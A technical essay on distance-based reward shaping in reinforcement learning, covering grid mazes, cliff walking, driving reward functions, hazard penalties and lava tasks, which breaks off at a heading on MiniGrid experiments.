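The Manhattan distance doesn't fall below its starting value of 4 until the thirteenth move. If the designer rewards the agent for ending an episode close to the goal by this measure, waiting at (3,7) is a local optimum, because the agent scores worse if it wanders a few cells away, although it would score much better by taking the route through the gap.

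### How a Q-table gets the agent out

Suppose a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.99 receives potential-based shaping. The potential is 0.99ᵐ⁻¹, where m is the Manhattan distance to the goal, except at the goal itself, where it is zero. This potential equals the optimal value each cell would have without the wall. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent behaves as if its Q-table had started at these values. At (3,7) the potential is 0.970, but the true value is 0.860 because the goal is 16 moves away.

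With α = 0.1 and a table that starts at zero, the agent's first push against the wall or the outer edge lowers the entry for that move to −0.00097. The first step down or left lowers its entry to −0.00193. After trying all four moves, the agent repeats the two pushes because they have the highest entries. A second push in each direction lowers both entries to −0.00194, so the agent then moves down or left.

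The agent soon returns to (3,7), because the entry for moving up from (3,6) is still close to zero. But the entries at (3,7) are now negative, and each return passes some of that loss to the entry for moving up. The low values spread down the column until the cells near the gap have higher values than those in the pocket. This takes many visits, because each try lowers an entry by only a thousandth or two and the correct entry for leaving (3,7) is −0.110. The agent cannot settle on pushing against the wall forever, because that would be worth −0.970.

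A simpler agent shows why such a process has to end. Each move counts as 1, with no discounting. For each cell, the agent keeps an estimate of the number of moves left to the goal, initially the Manhattan distance. It also knows which neighbouring cells are free. At each step it finds the free neighbour with the lowest estimate, sets its current cell's estimate to one more than that neighbour's, and moves to that neighbour. At (3,7), both free neighbours have an estimate of 5, so the estimate for (3,7) rises from 4 to 6.

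Each move raises the sum of the estimates for all cells except the agent's current one by exactly 1. No estimate can rise above the true shortest-path distance. The Manhattan distances are too low by 126 in total, and the start cell, which the sum initially leaves out, can add another 12, so the agent reaches the goal within 138 moves. The same argument gives a limit of 387 moves if all the estimates start at zero, and 12 if they start at the shortest-path distances. Manhattan distance ignores the wall, so the agent loses time in the pocket, but the limit is still better than with no distance at all.

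The starting Q-values matter here. With the potential −m/12, pushing against the wall at (3,7) earns a small positive reward, and the Q-value of that move climbs towards 0.33. The agent then depends on random moves to get out. Q-learning will eventually find the optimal policy if it keeps exploring every move, but on a large map that can take far more training than is practical.

### Why a policy-gradient agent may stay

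Early in training, if the agent receives a reward for being close to the goal, moving up column 3 usually turns out better than PPO's critic predicted and moving down turns out worse, so moving down becomes less probable. PPO has no table in which untried moves keep high values while the values of tried moves fall.

Once the critic has learned the value of an episode in the pocket, pushing against the wall is no better or worse than predicted, so nothing makes the push less likely. To do better, the agent has to move down six times before turning right. If each downward move has a probability of 25%, the agent makes six in a row in one attempt out of 4,096. At 5%, it does so in one attempt out of 64 million. PPO learns only from what the agent does, so as downward moves become rarer, it gets less of the evidence that would make them more common again.

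Exact potential-based shaping should weaken this trap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has learned V(s) − Φ(s), the potentials cancel in the error from which PPO learns:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s)

When the critic is accurate, the distance neither draws the agent into the pocket nor helps it leave. While the critic is still inaccurate, the shaping can push the policy into the pocket or out of it. A reward for the final distance, by contrast, remains part of the return even when the critic is perfect.

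### Paying for the final distance

Trott, Zheng and colleagues studied this kind of reward in *Keeping Your Distance* (2019). The agent receives 1 if it ends the episode within a small distance of the goal, and otherwise the negative of its distance from the goal. Every failure earns less than a success, so any final state with the highest reward solves the task. In most of the experiments, the agent received a reward only at the end of the episode, without discounting.

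Giving the distance reward only at the end of an episode doesn't remove the wall's effect. Without discounting, a progress bonus that rewards moving closer to the goal and penalizes moving away adds up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so it ranks episodes that miss the goal the same way the end-of-episode reward does. Neither reward sets the potential to zero at the end, which exact potential-based shaping would require without bootstrapping.

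The first example is a track shaped like a distorted circle. The agent controls its position on the track for five steps. Moving in one direction from the start reduces the straight-line distance to the goal until the agent reaches a point where any small movement increases it. The agent learned to stop there. When the researchers added a bonus for avoiding that point, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

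The second task is a 10 × 10 maze with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent has 50 steps to get from the bottom left to a goal near the top right. It observes its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. With the plain distance reward, PPO consistently sent the agent into a corridor at the top of the maze, and the agent never reached the goal in five runs. This happened despite an entropy bonus, an extra term that discourages the policy from becoming too predictable.

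In the third task, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one end of a U-shaped maze to the other. One policy chooses a nearby subgoal every 20 steps, and another moves the legs. Trott and colleagues trained the leg policy the same way throughout and varied only how they trained the subgoal policy. The plain distance reward again failed in all five runs.

### A distance reward that fails without a wall

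The fourth task has no obstacle. The agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and can switch the pixel at its position on or off. It has 50 steps to reproduce a target picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels, so the agent never has to increase it on the way to the goal.

PPO still made no progress. If the target has 20 lit pixels, a random switch is right only 20 times out of 169 and increases the distance the other 149 times. Early in training, the agent therefore learns to avoid switching before it learns where switching is useful. A squared distance did solve the bit-flipping task from the hindsight replay paper, but there the agent chose directly which bit to flip and did not have to move to it first.

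DQN gradually learned the pixel task, partly because it keeps taking random actions throughout training. It learned only with the distance reward at every step, never with a reward only at the end. PPO's failure here shows that rewarding an agent based on distance can teach it to avoid a necessary action, even when the distance is harmless as a description of progress.

### Pairs of attempts

The bonus on the circular track worked because the researchers knew where the agent would get stuck. In general, they give the agent an "anti-goal" a, a state to stay away from, and pay a failed attempt that ends in state s

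r' = min(0, d(s, a) − d(s, g))

where g is the goal. A success still earns 1. If the anti-goal on the walled grid is (3,7), Euclidean distance gives an agent −4 for ending there, −2 for ending at (3,4), −1.2 at (3,1), −0.6 in the gap and 0 at (5,1). Each stage of the way out now earns more than the one before. With Manhattan distance, every cell left of the wall earns −4, so walking out of the pocket at least costs nothing.

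Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, sets anti-goals automatically by having the agent make two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. Each attempt's final state serves as the anti-goal for the other. If both end at (3,7), each receives a reward of −4. If one ends at (3,4) instead, it receives −2 and the other receives −1, so both rewards are higher when the attempts end in different places.

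The attempt that ended closer to the goal still earns more, and learning from it would pull the policy back into the pocket. So the algorithm leaves the closer attempt out of training unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a distance ε of each other. As the agent learns to succeed, the anti-goal for a failed attempt is usually the goal. The two distances then cancel, and only the original reward of 1 for success remains.

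Trott and colleagues compared this with two methods that use the sparse reward: hindsight replay and a curiosity method that rewards the agent for outcomes a learned model failed to predict.

| Method | Point maze, runs that found the goal | Robot maze, runs that found the goal | Pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain distance | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | No progress |
| PPO, Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Learned |
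| Hindsight replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Learned quickly |
| Curiosity | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Failed |

The researchers also trained an agent to build block structures in Minecraft, using the change in distance after each placed block as the reward. The agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes with the plain distance reward, but learned to build with high accuracy with Sibling Rivalry.

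The method works only within a range of ε values. In the point maze, a small ε made the agent spread out without making much progress, and a large one sent it back into the top corridor. The researchers used 5 in a maze 10 units wide. The range of values that worked narrowed as U-shaped mazes got longer. The method also needs complete episodes between updates and two attempts at the same goal, though the attempts can start from slightly different places.

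These experiments show that PPO can get stuck behind a wall when it learns from a straight-line distance. None of them includes a shortest-path reward, so they do not test whether a distance that accounts for the wall would be enough to prevent this.

### Replacing the straight line with the shortest path

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, made that comparison in two mazes where the agent steers a ball by accelerating it. One maze has a fixed goal, and the other has two possible goals. Episodes last 1,000 steps and do not end when the ball reaches the goal. The researchers trained PPO and TD3, a successor of DDPG, with three kinds of reward:

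- a sparse reward of 1 at the goal
- a closeness reward of e⁻ᵈ at every step, where d is the Euclidean distance, and 1 at the goal
- a shortest-path reward of βᴰ⁺¹, where D is the number of cells to the goal along the maze's corridors and β is slightly below 1

The sparse reward gave inconsistent results because the agents explored too little. The Euclidean reward created local optima, especially in the maze with the fixed goal, and its success depended heavily on the layout. The shortest-path reward did better overall.

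On the walled grid, a reward of this kind can trap an agent without changing the optimal behavior. At (3,7), the Euclidean reward is e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 per step, so staying there forever is worth 1.8 with γ = 0.99. Walking to the goal and staying is worth about 86, if the agent keeps receiving 1 per step there. But the first steps out of the pocket earn less than 0.018, so an agent that has never seen the goal has no reason to take them.

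The shortest-path reward had advantages in this comparison besides its distance measure. Veviurko and colleagues tried several values of β and chose the best for each algorithm, whereas the Euclidean reward was the environment's default. For standard PPO and TD3, they also subtracted 1 from the shortest-path reward at every step, which should encourage exploration as a step penalty does.

How the reward was given mattered even with the correct distance. When the researchers gave the shortest-path reward only in every second, third or fourth cell, standard PPO and TD3 tended to settle in a cell that gave a reward. The researchers propose maximising the largest discounted reward in an episode instead of the sum. The agent also keeps track of the largest reward so far, so it loses nothing by leaving a place it has already visited. Agents trained this way learned with all four spacings.

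### The drone experiment

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two distances for a simulated quadrotor drone flying among obstacles. Before training, they computed shortest-path distances with Dijkstra's algorithm, which extends breadth-first search to moves of different lengths. The reward was proportional to how much this distance had shrunk since the previous decision, a hundredth of a second earlier, with a cap on gains and losses. The drone had a depth camera but no access to the map, which the program used only to calculate training rewards.

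The researchers tested each version in eight new environments, with 50 flights per environment at each target speed. The table gives the percentage of successful flights for each version, including one with an additional reward for keeping a safe speed and direction near obstacles.

| Target speed | Euclidean | Shortest path | Shortest path and safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% | 84.50% |
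| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% | 94.00% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% | 52.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% | 37.25% |

The shortest path's advantage over Euclidean distance grew from 10.5 percentage points at 3 m/s to 43.75 at 9 m/s. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to dead ends, such as U-shaped obstacles, where the Euclidean reward gives no way out. Faster flight also leaves less time to avoid a collision, so the Euclidean reward's 0% success rate at 9 m/s does not measure the effect of dead ends alone. At 3 m/s, the safety reward raised the success rate more than changing the distance measure did. Even with 400 flights per setting, it is hard to tell how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

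This reward is close to potential-based shaping, but it leaves out γ, and its cap can break the rule that a closed loop should yield no net reward. If a drone approaches slowly enough to receive its full reward and retreats fast enough to reach the cap on losses, it gains reward from the round trip. The paper describes the baseline only as using Euclidean distance as the navigation reward, so it is unclear whether the baseline rewarded progress or position.

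Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that Trott, Veviurko, Zhang and their colleagues did not use the exact potential-based formula, so their results don't separate the effect of the choice of distance from the effect of how the reward uses it. The drone study is still good evidence that the choice of distance matters in practice, because the gap is so large. For exact potential-based shaping, the closest test is Khabibullaev and Dandekar's own MiniGrid comparison, where a shortest-path potential led to faster learning than a Euclidean one on maps with lava.

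### Why a distance that is too short can still be useful

Walls can make a path longer but never shorter, so on a grid with four moves, Manhattan and Euclidean distance never overestimate the number of moves to the goal, with or without walls. In search algorithms, such an estimate is called admissible. A potential based on it is optimistic, because it never rates a cell below its true value.

A* search uses such an estimate to find a shortest route on a known map. For each cell s it has reached, it adds the number of moves so far, n(s), to the estimated number remaining, h(s). It always continues from the waiting cell with the lowest total. If h is admissible, the route A* has found when it selects the goal is a shortest one. If there were a shorter route, a cell on it would still be waiting with a lower total, and A* would have selected that cell before the goal.

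The pocket makes A* do some extra work but doesn't lead to a wrong answer. From (3,7), with the Manhattan distance as h, the starting total is 4, while the true route takes 16 moves. Fifteen cells left of the wall have totals below 16, and A* must examine all of them before it can finish. It can skip (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), whose totals are 18 or 20.

Shaping uses the same sum. Let each move cost 1, with no discounting, and let the potential be −h. When an agent that started at s₀ reaches s, the task reward and shaping reward it has received add up to

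−n(s) + Φ(s) − Φ(s₀) = −[n(s) + h(s)] + h(s₀)

Apart from the constant h(s₀), the shaped reward so far is the A* total, g + h, with its sign reversed. An agent that favours the highest shaped reward so far therefore favours the cells that A* would examine first. Unlike A*, the agent has to walk between cells, and Q-learning needs repeated visits to correct a bad estimate.

Model-based learners come closer to A*. They record where each move leads and what reward it gives, then plan with this model. R-max, a standard example, treats any move it hasn't tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore either performs well or tries an unfamiliar move and learns from it. This guarantees that, with high probability, the number of clearly suboptimal decisions is at most polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and actions.

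Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted shaping to such learners in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and showed that the learners keep this guarantee if the potential is admissible. Plain R-max treats all unfamiliar moves as equally promising, like A* with h = 0. With a Manhattan potential, it treats those closer to the goal as more promising. If the agent reaches the pocket on the walled grid, it records each blocked move and looks for another route. In a grid without randomness, one try per move is enough, and there are only 168 moves to learn.

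The guarantee is a worst-case limit and doesn't ensure fast learning. Rao and Whiteson point out in *V-MAX* that R-max performs poorly in practice because it explores each state randomly until it has enough data to use its model there. The guarantee also doesn't cover PPO, which does not plan with optimistic values for untried moves.

### When diagonal moves are possible

Manhattan and Euclidean distance can both overestimate the number of steps to the goal when a diagonal move counts as one step. On the open grid, the agent can then get from (1,1) to (7,7) in 6 steps, but the Manhattan distance is 12 and the Euclidean distance is about 8.5. The correct distance on this grid is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets.

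When diagonal moves are allowed, Manhattan distance can overestimate the number of moves left. A* may then return a route that is longer than necessary, and a learner may never try the best move. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and every entry in the agent's table effectively starts at minus the Manhattan distance to the goal. All entries for the starting cell, (1,1), are then −12. The agent moves right first and eventually learns to reach the goal from (2,1) in 6 moves, so the entry for moving right rises to −7. The diagonal move from (1,1) has a true value of −6, but if the agent hasn't tried it, its entry is still −12. An agent that always takes the move with the highest entry will keep using the 7-move route.

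If diagonal and straight moves both cost 1, half the Manhattan distance never overestimates the path cost, because the path needs at least as many moves as the larger of the two offsets, and the larger offset is never less than their average. If a diagonal move costs √2, Euclidean distance is admissible again. From corner to corner it is about 8.5, equal to the cost of six diagonal moves, while the Manhattan distance of 12 still overestimates that cost.

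## When does a distance term make an agent prefer a short dangerous route to a long safe one?

A safe route around a hazard often leads away from the goal at first, like the way out of the pocket at (3,7). A per-step distance penalty penalizes those extra steps, and with enough weight it can make a short route through the hazard optimal. Exact potential-based shaping cannot do this. However, if the task reward penalizes death too little relative to time, an agent may prefer the dangerous route even without shaping, and adding a potential will not change that preference.

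### Two routes to one goal

Take a grid with five columns and three rows. The agent starts at (1,1), the goal is at (5,1), and a wall fills the three middle cells of row 2. The direct route runs along row 1 and takes 4 steps, but the floor at (3,1) gives way one time in ten and kills the agent. The detour goes up two cells, across four and down two, which takes 8 steps and carries no risk. Reaching the goal earns 1, dying earns −1, and every step costs 0.01. Without discounting, the expected returns are

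detour: 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92

direct: 0.9 × (1 − 0.04) + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.02) = 0.762

Now add a penalty of c times the Manhattan distance after each step. On the detour, the distances are 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 26c. On the direct route they are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 6, or to 5 if the agent dies on the second step. The average penalty is 5.9c. The direct route becomes optimal when

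0.762 − 5.9c > 0.92 − 26c

which means c > 0.158/20.1, or about 0.008. With c = 0.01, the direct route is worth 0.703 and the detour 0.66.

The table compares this penalty with other distance terms, treating the fatal step like any other unless the potential is set to zero there.

| Added reward | Direct route | Detour | Direct route becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, Manhattan distance | −5.9c | −26c | above c = 0.008 |
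| Penalty, Euclidean distance | −5.9c | −20.3c | above c = 0.011 |
| Penalty, shortest path avoiding (3,1) | −11.9c | −28c | above c = 0.010 |
| Two-sided progress bonus | +3.8c | +4c | never |
| Potential-based, zero at death | +4c | +4c | never |

The third row assumes that (3,1) itself counts as two moves from the goal. Measuring distance around the hazard barely raises the threshold, because the detour still has twice as many steps and the agent receives a penalty at each one. Correcting the distance therefore does not make a per-step penalty safe.

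With potential-based shaping, an agent earns 3c if the step from (2,1) kills it and c if it survives, but a survivor collects the other 2c on the way to the goal. The two-sided bonus gives an agent that dies only the reward for the progress it has made, so it acts like an extra death penalty of 2c. A one-sided bonus would favour the detour, which earns 6c against 3.8c for the short route, but once c exceeds 0.02, pacing back and forth earns more than either route.

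The distance penalty also changes how much risk the agent accepts. If the floor gives way with probability p, the direct route is worth 0.96 − 1.98p before shaping, so the task reward favours it only when p is below about 2%. With the Manhattan penalty, the limit becomes

p = (0.04 + 20c)/(1.98 − c)

This is 12% for c = 0.01, 22% for c = 0.02 and 54% for c = 0.05. At c = 0.05, the optimal policy avoids four extra steps by taking a route that kills the agent about half the time.

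### When the task reward prices harm too low

Suppose the floor gives way only one time in a hundred. The direct route is then worth

0.99 × 0.96 − 0.01 × 1.02 = 0.940

and the detour is still worth 0.92. The direct route is optimal under the task reward alone. Potential-based shaping adds 4c to both returns, whatever the weight, so it preserves this preference too. Policy invariance protects whatever the task reward asks for, including a risk that the designer would not accept.

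The designer can find the fault in a reward by comparing the two routes' returns with and without the shaping term. If the detour has the higher return only without shaping, the shaping term is at fault. If the detour has the lower return either way, the task reward gives too much weight to time or too little to harm, and the designer has to change one of those weights.

Discounting can cause the same problem as a step cost. Suppose there is no step cost, death ends the episode with no reward, and γ is 0.99. The direct route is worth (1 − p) × 0.99³ and the detour 0.99⁷, so the agent accepts a risk of death of up to 3.9% to arrive four steps sooner. Many grid tasks with lava use rewards like these.

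### Walking beside a cliff

The standard example of a short dangerous route is the cliff walk in the temporal-difference learning chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018). The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The start and goal are in the bottom corners, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The reward has no distance term. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

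Sutton and Barto compared Q-learning with Sarsa. Q-learning updates each entry using the best action in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the action a' that the agent actually takes there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

Both agents made a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the route along the cliff edge, and Sarsa learned the longer route higher up. Q-learning had the lower return during training because its random moves sometimes took it over the cliff.

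A random move goes down one time in four, so an agent above the cliff has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step and about a 22% chance of falling at least once over ten cells. With a penalty of 100 per fall, this risk lowers the expected return far more than the four extra steps along the top would. Sarsa's values include this risk, while Q-learning's values are for an agent that makes no random moves, for which the edge is safe. UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) notes that Sarsa's policy is safer but not optimal on a smaller grid. Zhong's *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* found the same trade of extra steps for safety.

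Sarsa's preference for the safer route therefore depends on exploration. If the random moves gradually stop, both algorithms converge on the route along the edge. Potential-based shaping does not change this comparison, even with random moves.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that if the agent still slips after training, the longer path may be optimal, depending on the slip probability and the penalty for falling. In their version, a fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, and the goal earns 100. On a twelve-column grid without discounting, a fall from the edge lowers the return by about 195 on average, while walking one row higher adds two steps. Moving away from the edge is worthwhile once the agent slips in a random direction on more than about 0.4% of its moves. A penalty equal to the Manhattan distance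 lowers the return of the higher route by a further 25 and raises that threshold to several per cent.

### Added rewards on the cliff

Forbes and colleagues tested whether an added reward would move an agent off the optimal path, using a novelty bonus rather than a distance term. The bonus comes from random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict another's output and the agent earns more in states where the prediction is poor. They trained Q-learning agents for 4,000 episodes with slipping turned off, and ran each method ten times.

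The agent without a bonus learned to follow the edge to the goal. With the plain novelty bonus, it never reached the goal, because wandering around the grid earned more reward. The researchers then made the bonus potential-based by subtracting its discounted total on the last step. This guarantees policy invariance, but the agent still failed. They argue that an agent given small bonuses throughout an episode and a large deduction at the end first learns to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal.

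Also subtracting the average bonus from each step solved this problem. The agent then took the same route along the edge as the agent without a bonus, and both earned the same average return. This is the correct outcome in a deterministic grid because the edge is the best route under the task reward.

On a longer cliff, 50 columns wide, no agent had a stable route after 10,000 episodes of at most 100 steps. Returns stayed below −100, which suggests that the agents usually explored and then fell. The corrected bonus gave a significantly higher return than no bonus, but the plain bonus did not.

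In these tests, the added reward mainly distracted the agent from the goal and did not make it choose a more dangerous route. But Forbes and colleagues mention earlier work that found agents with this novelty bonus became noticeably "risk seeking" once they had exhausted the easy bonuses.

### Rewards for driving

Some published reward functions for self-driving cars reward progress enough to outweigh the penalty for a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, the researchers could calculate the return of a car that stays parked and of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher return.

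A progress bonus can outweigh a crash penalty. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a car 1 for each of four steps forward and −1 for then crashing. The total is 3, while a parked car gets 0. A crash penalty above 4 would make parking score higher on this drive, but a longer drive could outweigh that penalty too. If the car earns 1 per cell and crashes halfway along a route of D cells, its return is D/2 − L, where L is the crash penalty. Crashing therefore scores higher than staying parked whenever D is greater than 2L.

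Measuring distance along the road does not prevent this. The 2017 paper on the CARLA driving simulator, the source of one of the seven reward functions, rewards progress along the shortest path. As Knox lists the function, each unit of progress adds 1 to the reward, while the worst possible collision damage subtracts 0.000002.

Knox and colleagues also tested the reward functions' risk tolerance. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

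G(parked) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash)

Here G is the undiscounted return. Suppose success earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. The break-even probability of success, p, is then 5/6, so the reward favours driving even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. At break-even, there are five successful trips for each crash. If a crashed trip covers half the route, that is one crash per 5.5 trip lengths, or one every 55 km for a 10 km journey.

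None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers' estimate for that group. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate of sober teenagers by 37, but a severalfold error would not change the result. A stronger objection to the comparison is that these were research projects in simulators. Knox and colleagues say one of them, a racing game, should not have to meet real-world standards.

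Not all of these failures come from shaping. Getting closer to the destination is part of the purpose of driving, so a progress reward may belong to the task. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight described the task reward and the shaping separately. Without that separation, nobody can compare routes under the task reward alone. The researchers recommend defining both rewards and reporting the return with and without shaping.

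### How large a hazard penalty has to be

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for dying. Let death earn −L in the two-route grid. With a Manhattan distance penalty of weight c, the detour is optimal from the start when

L > (0.04 + 20c)/p + c − 0.98

| Chance of death on the direct route | No distance penalty | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None needed | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 23 | 103 |
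| 0.1% | 39 | 239 | 1,039 |

The death penalty needed to make an agent prefer the long safe route is roughly inversely proportional to the risk of dying on the short one, and the distance term multiplies the penalty needed. Removing the distance term, or replacing it with a potential-based one, avoids the need for this increase.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a general penalty for tasks without discounting in which every hazard ends the episode. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in a hazard as low as possible from every state. Their formula for the reward at a hazard is

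R = min[R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C]

Two policies' task returns can differ by at most about (R_max − R_min) × D, where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, and D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode under any policy that is sure to end it. C measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. If the less safe policy is at least C more likely to die, a penalty for dying larger than (R_max − R_min) × D / C outweighs anything that policy could gain.

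The paper defines C as the smallest such difference in safety between any two policies. By that definition, C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the formula makes sense only if C is the smallest nonzero difference. For the two-route grid with a 10% risk, leaving out the original death reward, D is 10.8, C is 0.1 and the formula gives −108, although a death reward of −1 was already enough. This contradicts the claim by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that any weaker penalty than theirs leads to an unsafe optimal policy. The formula is better read as giving a safe choice of penalty than the smallest one that works.

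The researchers tested penalties from 0 to 5 on a small lava grid where a quarter of moves slipped. Low penalties led to policies that often ended in lava, while high penalties slowed learning. Their algorithm does not need to calculate D and C. It sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. This gave a good balance between failures and training time, and the penalty grew as slipping became more common.

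They also tested the method on a simulated robot that earned rewards for reaching a goal and for moving towards it. Any collision with a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. Standard policy-gradient training produced high returns but many collisions, because the robot took short, risky paths. With the learned penalty, it collided much less often and still reached goals, though its return was lower. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower return to the reward for moving towards the goal. The setup resembles the two-route example, but they did not train the robot without that reward, so the experiment does not show how much of the risk-taking the reward caused.

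A large penalty can also fail if the program clips rewards, a practice Knox warns about. A program that limits every reward to between −1 and 1 reduces a crash penalty of a million to the same size as a goal reward of 1.

Another objection is that a severe crash penalty may teach an agent to stay where it is, because its early attempts to move are so dangerous. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and should not determine the task reward. The designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

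### Keeping safety out of the reward

A designer can also restrict the agent's actions directly. In the two-route grid, a rule that blocks the move into (3,1) makes the detour optimal for any positive c, though the distance penalty may still slow learning.

Dalal et al. (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built such a rule for agents with continuous actions. Before training, they recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and trained a small network to predict how an action would change each safety measure, such as the distance from a wall. During training, a safety layer checked every action the policy proposed. If the predicted result broke a limit, the layer replaced the action with the nearest one predicted to stay within the limits.

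The researchers compared the safety layer with penalties near the boundary in four tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, with ten runs each. Every width led to many violations, and the best width differed between tasks without a clear pattern. The agent with the safety layer had no violations in any run and learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, it was the only agent that learned to reach the target.

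These results depend on favourable conditions. The layer predicts one step ahead, so it needs a margin in which the agent can still stop or turn. It also assumes that an action affects the safety measures smoothly and that only one limit matters at a time. The agent could break the limits during the random episodes before training, so the record of zero violations covers only later episodes.

Other methods train the policy to keep its expected harm below a limit, without checking each action. Nangue Tasse and colleagues included two of these in their 2023 robot experiment. One was constrained policy optimization, and the other was a version of standard training with a Lagrangian penalty, which adjusts the weight on harm during training. Both had high failure rates, even with the limit set to zero.

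A limit above zero on the probability of death may also permit more than the designer intended. Suppose the limit is 5% and the direct route has a 10% risk of death. With a distance penalty of weight 0.01, the agent prefers the direct route, and the best policy within the limit takes it in half of all episodes.

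## Does distance shaping cause more accidents while the agent learns?

Exact potential-based shaping leaves the best route unchanged, but the agent has to find that route by trial and error and can die while learning. A negative distance potential increases this risk because it gives the agent a large positive reward for any step that ends the episode, including a step into lava. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents on small maps with lava, agents with a Euclidean potential died in more than half of their early episodes, over twice as often as agents without shaping.

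Bahrpeyma recommends that researchers report separately whether shaping preserves the objective, whether learning remains stable, and whether the information used for shaping stays accurate in the states the agent comes to visit. Using a potential difference as the shaping term guarantees only that the objective is preserved.

The task reward may not discourage accidents either. In many lava tasks, dying and running out of time both earn 0. Until the agent has reached the goal at least once, such a reward gives it no reason to prefer a timeout to death.

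### The reward for stepping into lava

Take the walled 7 × 7 grid, but fill column 4 with lava instead of wall, leaving the gap at row 1. Let the potential be −d/D, where d is the Euclidean distance to the goal and D is its value at the start, about 8.5. The potential is then −1 at the start and, as the guarantee requires, zero in terminal states. A step from s into lava earns

F = γ × 0 − Φ(s) = d(s)/D

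A safe step can shorten the distance by at most one cell, so the most it can earn is

F = [d(s) − γ(d(s) − 1)]/D = [γ + (1 − γ)d(s)]/D

Halfway to the goal, with γ = 0.99, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best step forward earns about +0.12. The lava step gives the agent all the remaining shaping reward at once, whereas walking to the goal gives it in small amounts over many steps. The discounted shaping reward from the start totals 1 either way, so stepping into lava is never optimal.

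PPO can still learn the wrong thing for a while. A new critic predicts values near zero, so a step into lava from halfway turns out about 0.5 better than predicted, and PPO makes it more probable. Once the critic has learned V(s) − Φ(s), the error for the same step is

0 − Φ(s) − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = −V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected task return from s. If the agent sometimes reaches the goal from s, the error is negative and PPO makes the fatal step less likely. The extra danger should therefore be greatest early in training.

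*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same effect in a task where a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has the coffee and −1 afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 before the robot has the coffee or 1.0 afterwards, while picking up the coffee earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0.

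Shaping nevertheless improved Q-learning in the coffee tasks, possibly because of the table's starting values. Every entry began at 2, so a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration was below the starting estimate. With those numbers, the first break lowers the entry for that action ten times as much as the first uneventful step lowers the entry for that step. If the table had started at zero, the first break would have raised its entry instead.

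### What a positive potential does instead

Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal cell reverses the sign of the reward for dying. The table uses the shortest-path distance b, which is 12 at the start. The first three rows are for a cell six moves from the goal.

| Step | Φ = −b/12 | Φ = 1 − b/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the goal | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Turning on the spot | +0.005 | −0.005 |
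| Into lava | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Into the goal, from the next cell | +0.08 | −0.92 |

The shift penalises every ending, so the agent also loses 0.92 when it reaches the goal. In MiniGrid, with a time limit of 324 steps, the task reward for reaching the goal after n steps is 1 − 0.9n/324, which is below 0.92 by step 30. An untrained agent usually takes longer than that, so its first successes usually end with a negative reward. The agent has already collected the matching positive rewards on the way, but it has to learn to connect them with the route.

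A positive potential should make early deaths less common, though Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried theirs only on maps without lava.

### The MiniGrid experiments

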